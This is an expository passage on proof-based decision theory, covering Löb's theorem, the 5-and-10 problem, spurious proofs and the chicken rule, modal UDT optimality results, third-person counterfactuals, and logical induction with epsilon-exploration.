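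Löb's theorem can lead to a proof that makes its own conclusion true. Levine's example is FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Let φ be the statement that two FairBots cooperate when they play each other. If φ is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and φ is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ, and both FairBots cooperate.

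In the 5-and-10 problem, the same mechanism works against the agent. Benson-Tilsen derives the result along these lines, for an agent that checks the payoff 5 first for the 5-dollar action and the payoff 0 first for the 10-dollar action:

1. PA proves that taking 5 yields 5, so the agent records 5 for that action.
2. Suppose "the agent takes 5" is provable. Then "the agent does not take 10" is provable too, and so is "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0".
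3. The agent checks 0 first for the 10-dollar action, so it records 0.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes 5.

PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if 'the agent takes 5' is provable, then the agent takes 5". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes 5, and because PA is sound, the agent really takes 5.

"If the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true in classical logic because the agent doesn't take 10, so the argument contains no false statement. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, stress that the error is stable, so an agent can't get rid of it by thinking for longer. In their version, the agent takes 10 by default and takes 5 only if it finds a proof that 5 yields more. It takes 10 if its search is short, but always takes 5 if the search is long enough.

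A mirror-image argument does not prove that the agent takes 10; if it did, PA would be inconsistent. Its first step requires PA to show that the agent records 10 for the 10-dollar action. The agent checks 0 first for that action, so PA would have to rule out a proof that taking 10 yields 0, which it can't do without proving its own consistency.

A natural response is to make the agent look at short proofs first, in the hope that the sensible ones are shorter. Demski and Garrabrant agree that this works in the simplest version of the problem, but spurious proofs can be short too. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, considers an environment that runs a long calculation before paying out the 10. The sensible proof has to include the steps of that calculation, while the spurious proof can leave them out and stays about as long as before. Slepnev also constructs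 a malicious proof searcher that gets an agent to accept 5 instead of 10 by feeding it a valid proof, so checking proofs for validity doesn't protect the agent. Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

### Playing chicken

Slepnev's 2011 model avoids the problem with a rule from Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to UDT. The agent has a halting oracle and a formal theory such as PA, and it follows three steps:

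1. If the theory proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that the theory proves it yields. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is known as *playing chicken with the universe*. Nesov's wording was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". A sound theory can never prove that the agent won't take an action, because the agent would respond by taking it, and the theorem would be false. The agent therefore never takes an action in the first step.

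Slepnev applies the model to Newcomb's problem. The environment's program calls A() twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to pay the agent. From this code alone, the theory proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If it also proved that taking one box yields $42, the contradictory payoffs would let it prove that the agent does not take one box. The first step would then make the agent take one box, so the theory would have proved something false, which a sound theory cannot do. The theory therefore proves only the two sensible payoffs, and the agent takes one box.

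This partly explains how a deterministic agent can consider actions it won't take. Since the agent takes one box, "if it took both" is a counterpossible. But the theory the agent uses can't prove that it takes one box, so the supposition is consistent with the theory. According to Slepnev, the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

Earlier versions of the idea limited the length of proofs instead. Slepnev objected that such a limit is arbitrary and that nobody can derive it from the environment's program. With no limit and no chicken rule, the agent might stop at a silly proof before it reached the serious one.

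### Why the search starts from the best outcome

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure has no chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen's main theorem explains why it can work without one. The theorem predicts an agent's action from the true payoffs and the first payoff the agent checks for each action. In the 5-and-10 problem, with ties going to the 10-dollar action, it predicts that the agent takes 5 if the first payoff it checks for the 10-dollar action is lower than both the first payoff it checks for the 5-dollar action and that action's true payoff, which is 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

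| First payoff checked for taking 5 | First payoff checked for taking 10 | Are both numbers higher? | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes: 5 and 5 are above 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | Yes: 5 and 10 are above 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | No: 0 is not above 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | No: 5 is not above 10 | 10 |

In the third row, the agent chooses the right action by luck. If the payoffs of the two actions were swapped, an agent that checked 0 first for both would still take the action favored by the tie-breaking rule, and would get 5. An agent that checks 10 first for both gets 10 either way.

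Benson-Tilsen concludes that starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are. (When the number of possible payoffs is finite, there is a small exception that the proof overlooks: the action that wins ties can start from the second-highest payoff.)

The reason is that the first check also detects spurious proofs. PA proves that taking 5 yields 5, so it proves that taking 5 yields 10 exactly when it proves that the agent won't take 5. An agent that checks 10 first would then record the highest possible payoff for taking 5, and would have to take 5 or another action with the same recorded payoff, as if it were playing chicken. If there is no highest payoff, Benson-Tilsen has the agent first check for an infinite one. PA can prove that an action yields an infinite payoff only by proving that the agent won't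 take it, so this check is the chicken rule itself.

The paper's procedure has the same effect, because it checks the best outcome for every action before it considers any other outcome. It is slightly more permissive than Slepnev's agent. The 2014 report's stronger claim, that a sound theory rules out none of the agent's actions even when ruling one out would be harmless, would have been true of Slepnev's agent.

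Benson-Tilsen is not wholly satisfied with playing chicken, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The paper's procedure has no separate rule to delete, but an agent that rearranged its search could lose the protection in the same way.

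## Where proof search still gives wrong answers or none

An agent that runs the paper's procedure on itself gets the best outcome that PA can prove is attainable, but sometimes PA can prove very little, most simply when the outcome depends on chance. Against the opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time, cooperating yields 2 or 0 depending on a random variable, so PA can't prove that it yields either. The same goes for defecting. The procedure finds no proof for any outcome, so it returns the alphabetically first action, "cooperate". That happens to be right here, but the agent also cooperates with an opponent who copies it 70% of the time, even though defecting would be worth 0.2 more.

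Someone who knows the probabilities could rewrite E() to return the average payoff. PA would then prove that cooperating with the 80% opponent yields 1.6 and defecting yields 1.4. But PA also can't settle some questions that don't involve chance. Suppose the environment rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. Action 1 is the right choice, but PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove what either action yields. The procedure then falls back on its default, which may be action 2.

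Soares and Fallenstein expect proof search to leave gaps when other agents are also searching for proofs to predict what the agent will do. Such an agent does one thing if its search succeeds and another if it fails. PA can't prove that a search through its own proofs fails, because that would also prove its own consistency, so it often can't prove what the other agent does.

### When a stronger proof system helps

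Fallenstein found a class of problems in which a stronger proof system always fixes these failures. The result is about *modal UDT*, a version of the procedure that represents both the agent and its environment as formulas in provability logic, a simple formal language with a symbol for "PA proves that".

The result applies to *provably extensional* problems, those in which any two agents that take the same action provably get the same outcome. A problem qualifies if the environment only runs the agent's program and does not depend on what PA can prove about it. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem is an example, because E() calls A() to determine the contents of the opaque box.

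For every problem in this class, there is a true statement that, when added to PA as an axiom, lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent could get. Since the outcome depends only on the action, this statement can be a true table of which action yields which outcome. With the table as an axiom, the agent can prove what the best action yields, so its search stops at that outcome at the latest. It can't stop at a better one. If it did, it would take the corresponding action and, because the enlarged theory is sound, get an outcome better than any in the table, which is impossible.

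Adding the table as an axiom looks like giving the agent the answer. Fallenstein's follow-up post, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, uses a weaker condition. Modal UDT does at least as well as a rival decision theory if its proof system can prove what the rival chooses and gets. According to a comment on the post, Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff simplified this further, so that a strong enough consistency axiom is always sufficient. The weakest such axiom states that PA is consistent, the next that PA is still consistent with the first axiom added, and so on. The weakest is enough in the example above, because it lets the agent prove that action 1 earns the reward.

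No single axiom of this kind works for every problem. For any decision theory written in provability logic, there is an "evil" problem that gives the second-best outcome to agents that do what the theory does on that problem, and the best outcome to everyone else. Evil problems are provably extensional, so a version of modal UDT with a strong enough axiom can work out what the first theory does and do something else, but that version has its own evil problem.

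### When the environment predicts the agent

The guarantee does not extend to environments that predict the agent by searching for proofs about it. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, gave two problems, each with actions *a* and *b*. In the first, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes *a*, and in the second, if and only if PA proves that it takes *b*. A program that always outputs *a* succeeds in the first, and one that always outputs *b* succeeds in the second, but no decision theory written in provability logic succeeds in both.

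The argument runs as follows:

1. Such a theory learns about its environment only by checking whether certain sentences are provable.
2. If PA were inconsistent, every sentence would be provable. Every check would succeed in both problems, so the theory would choose the same action in both.
3. PA can prove the conditional in step 2.
4. Suppose the theory succeeds in both problems. Then PA proves that it takes *a* in the first and *b* in the second, and therefore that it chooses differently.
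5. From steps 3 and 4, PA proves that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, it can do this only if it is inconsistent, which it is not.

A stronger proof system doesn't help the agent, because the argument covers agents that use one.

The paper's own procedure succeeds in the first problem and fails in the second if it checks *a* before *b*. In the first problem, Löb's theorem helps the agent, as it helps two FairBots cooperate. If PA proves that the agent takes *a*, then PA also proves that *a* yields the good outcome, and the agent takes *a* at its first check. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent takes *a*.

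In the second problem, the agent takes *b* because the only implication PA proves is that *b* leads to the bad outcome. PA can't prove that the agent takes *b*, because it can't prove that the earlier check on *a* failed.

### A game that rewards the worse predictor

In other cases, PA proves everything the agent needs, but the result still looks bad. One example is a game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Slepnev and include in the 2014 report but not in the conference paper. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

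The agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know the details of how UDT works, but has heard that it predicts very well. The human reasons that the agent will foresee a 9 and respond with 1, and so writes 9. PA then proves that writing 1 yields $1, that writing 0 yields nothing, and that any number above 1 yields nothing because it takes the total over 10, so the agent writes 1.

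Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent can lose out to a human by being better at predicting. The human commits to a number without simulating the agent, and the agent has to adapt to that number, so the human's ignorance has the same effect as moving first.

It is less clear that the procedure has made a mistake. Since the human writes 9, no other number would earn the agent more than $1. With any two numbers that add up to 10, including 5 and 5, neither player can gain by changing only their own. The agent would have done better if the human had expected it to refuse a lopsided split, but the human's expectation came from a general impression of UDT. To take this into account, the agent would have to treat that impression as depending on its own algorithm. If the human's program writes 9 whatever A() outputs, no proof about the program shows such a dependence. The graph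 approach has a similar difficulty with algorithms that are related to A() without referring to it.

### Judging what another program should have done

Spurious proofs can still lead the procedure to recommend Med for a program that always outputs Low. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein proposes a test that rejects such proofs. An action leads to an outcome only if both of these conditions hold:

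- PA proves that if the program takes the action, the outcome follows.
- PA does not prove that the program doesn't take the action.

For the program that always outputs Low, the test finds that Low leads to 1. Med and High fail the second condition, so the test returns "unknown" for both. It also returns "unknown" when PA doesn't refute the action but can't prove which outcome it leads to, as in the problem that depends on PA's consistency.

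Fallenstein explains the difference between the two kinds of "unknown" in terms of *models* of PA, structures in which all its axioms are true. The ordinary numbers are one such model, and PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true in every model. A deterministic program takes only one action in the ordinary numbers, but it may take other actions in other models. These models serve as the impossible worlds that a theory of counterpossibles needs. If PA proves that the program doesn't take an action, there is no model in which it does, so there is no outcome to examine. If PA doesn't settle the outcome of an action, the outcome differs among the models in which the program takes it.

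The test gives full answers for an agent that runs the paper's procedure against its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. PA proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and it refutes neither action. For two programs that only print "cooperate", the test doesn't determine what defecting would have led to, even though they act just as the agent and its copy do.

Fallenstein considers "unknown" a reasonable answer for such simple programs. In provability logic, a program with a constant output reduces to the symbols for "true" and "false". These symbols may also occur in the environment's formula for other reasons, and nothing marks which occurrences stand for the program. In the 2014 report, Soares and Fallenstein similarly ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and how complex an algorithm must be to count as one.

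But the paper's goal is to find a process that identifies the best action from a description of the problem, and anyone reading the payoffs can see that High is best. The test gives no answer rather than a wrong one, so a programmer can't use it to learn that a program with a fixed output is making a poor choice.

When the test gives an outcome for every action, modal UDT always takes the action with the best outcome. Fallenstein's earlier result compares the agent with other agents that could have been in its place. The test instead compares what the same agent would have got from different actions, which is closer to the paper's question.

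### A case where the test passes and the answer still seems wrong

Fallenstein then found a problem in which the test gives an outcome for every action, but one of the outcomes seems wrong. There are two actions and three outcomes:

| Action | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1 | Best |
| 1 | PA proves that the agent avoids action 1 | Worst |
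| 2 | None | Middle |

Modal UDT takes action 2, even though an agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. That outcome requires that PA has not proved that the agent avoids action 1. Because PA is sound, it can't prove that an agent avoids action 1 if the agent in fact takes it. A program that always takes action 1, for example, gets the best outcome.

The reason is another application of Löb's theorem. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't". To apply the theorem, PA has to show that φ is true if φ is provable:

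1. Suppose φ is provable. By the rules of the problem, it is then also provable that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.
2. The agent checks action 1 and then action 2 for the best outcome, and then does the same for the middle outcome. PA proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome, so the search stops there at the latest.
3. The agent can therefore take action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome or to the middle one.
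4. Either proof would contradict the one in step 1, since an action can't lead to two different outcomes. PA would then prove that the agent doesn't take action 1.
5. So if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't, which is what φ states.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, so it also proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. The agent finds no proof that action 1 leads to anything better, so it takes action 2 and gets the middle outcome.

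Fallenstein's test accepts this reasoning. PA doesn't prove that the agent won't take action 1, because if it did, it would also prove that action 1 leads to the best outcome, and the agent would take action 1 at its first check. Both conditions therefore hold, so by the test's standard, action 1 leads to the worst outcome and the agent has chosen correctly.

The implicit chicken rule that protects the agent from spurious proofs causes the problem. In every model of PA where the agent takes action 1, the sentence "PA proves that the agent avoids action 1" is true. These are exactly the models in which the environment gives the worst outcome. In the ordinary natural numbers that sentence is false, so action 1 should lead to the best outcome.

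Whether the test is wrong depends on what we hold fixed. If we keep the fact that PA doesn't refute action 1 and change only the action, action 1 leads to the best outcome. It leads to the worst if we instead ask how this algorithm could have output 1, because the algorithm would have done so only after finding a proof that rules action 1 out. Fallenstein takes the first view, and it is hard to accept that an agent should avoid action 1 because of a proof that doesn't exist.

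A stronger proof system solves this problem. If the agent can assume that PA is consistent, it can prove that action 1 leads to the best outcome, so it takes action 1. But the stronger agent fails in the same way on an analogous problem whose rules refer to the stronger system instead of PA.

Modal UDT also does badly on its evil problem, but Fallenstein considers the present case more troubling. An evil problem compares the agent with its own algorithm, so the agent would still have got the second-best outcome if that algorithm had chosen differently. The test's result matches intuition there, but in the present case the wrong action passes the test and nothing indicates a problem.

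### Expected utility and probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs could rate each action by its expected utility given that A() outputs it. This would handle chance, but it brings back EDT's problem with deterministic agents. Probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including the output of a known program on a known input, so conditioning on any other output requires dividing by zero.

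Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a theory of *logical uncertainty* might help. A logically uncertain reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing what the program outputs. No satisfactory theory of this kind existed in 2015.

A year later, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, including Soares, supplied much of what was missing in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and refines it over time, while a slower process lists theorems one by one. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The main requirement is that no trading strategy a computer can generate efficiently may earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

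Traders can correct the prices without knowing which sentences are true. If a sentence and its negation together cost well under $1, a trader can buy both and make a sure profit. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market values a trader's shares in every world that is logically consistent with the theorems listed so far. If shares had paid out only on proofs, traders would have been betting on whether sentences are provable instead of whether they are true.

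The algorithm often forms beliefs about claims before they are proved. For instance, if there is no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, it learns to assign about 10% probability to the claim that a particular one is a 7. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own probabilities while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from such a reasoner and prove that theirs has the first twelve. The sixteenth is giving reasonable answers to counterpossible questions, for which they cite Soares and Fallenstein. They call their algorithm's performance on the sixteenth "interesting but unclear".

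Garrabrant and colleagues use Fermat's last theorem as an example. If you had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, the answer would have been that some elliptic curves are not modular. After the proof in 1994, classical logic also allows the answer that 1 = 2. A logical inductor has to treat the theorem's falsehood as a real possibility until the theorem is proved, and if the proof takes a long time, its beliefs about what would follow are probably sensible. But the probability that the theorem is false still falls to zero in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that the conditional probabilities are reasonable.

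The same applies to an agent's own actions. Before the inductor has worked out what A() does, every action can have a positive probability, so the expected utilities are defined. But traders have little reason to correct them for an action the agent won't take. Suppose a share in "A() = *a*" costs 0.1 cents and a share in "A() = *a* and the outcome is good" costs 0.01 cents. The implied probability of a good outcome given *a* is 10%. A trader who knows it should be 90% can buy the second share, but both shares become worthless once it is clear that the agent doesn't take *a*.

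Forcing the agent to take each action occasionally would produce the missing evidence. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this method, called *epsilon-exploration*, in their 2019 survey. It works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore, and they suggest a probabilistic version of playing chicken, in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one.

Exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action routinely. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unforeseen or unpunished, but an applicant disposed to steal wouldn't get the job.

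The same flaw appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. Suppose both copies normally cooperate, but each independently defects 1% of the time to explore. When one copy explores, the other nearly always cooperates, so defecting earns 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98 on average, while cooperating earns 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. If the copies learn from these averages, both will switch to defecting, and each will then usually get 1.
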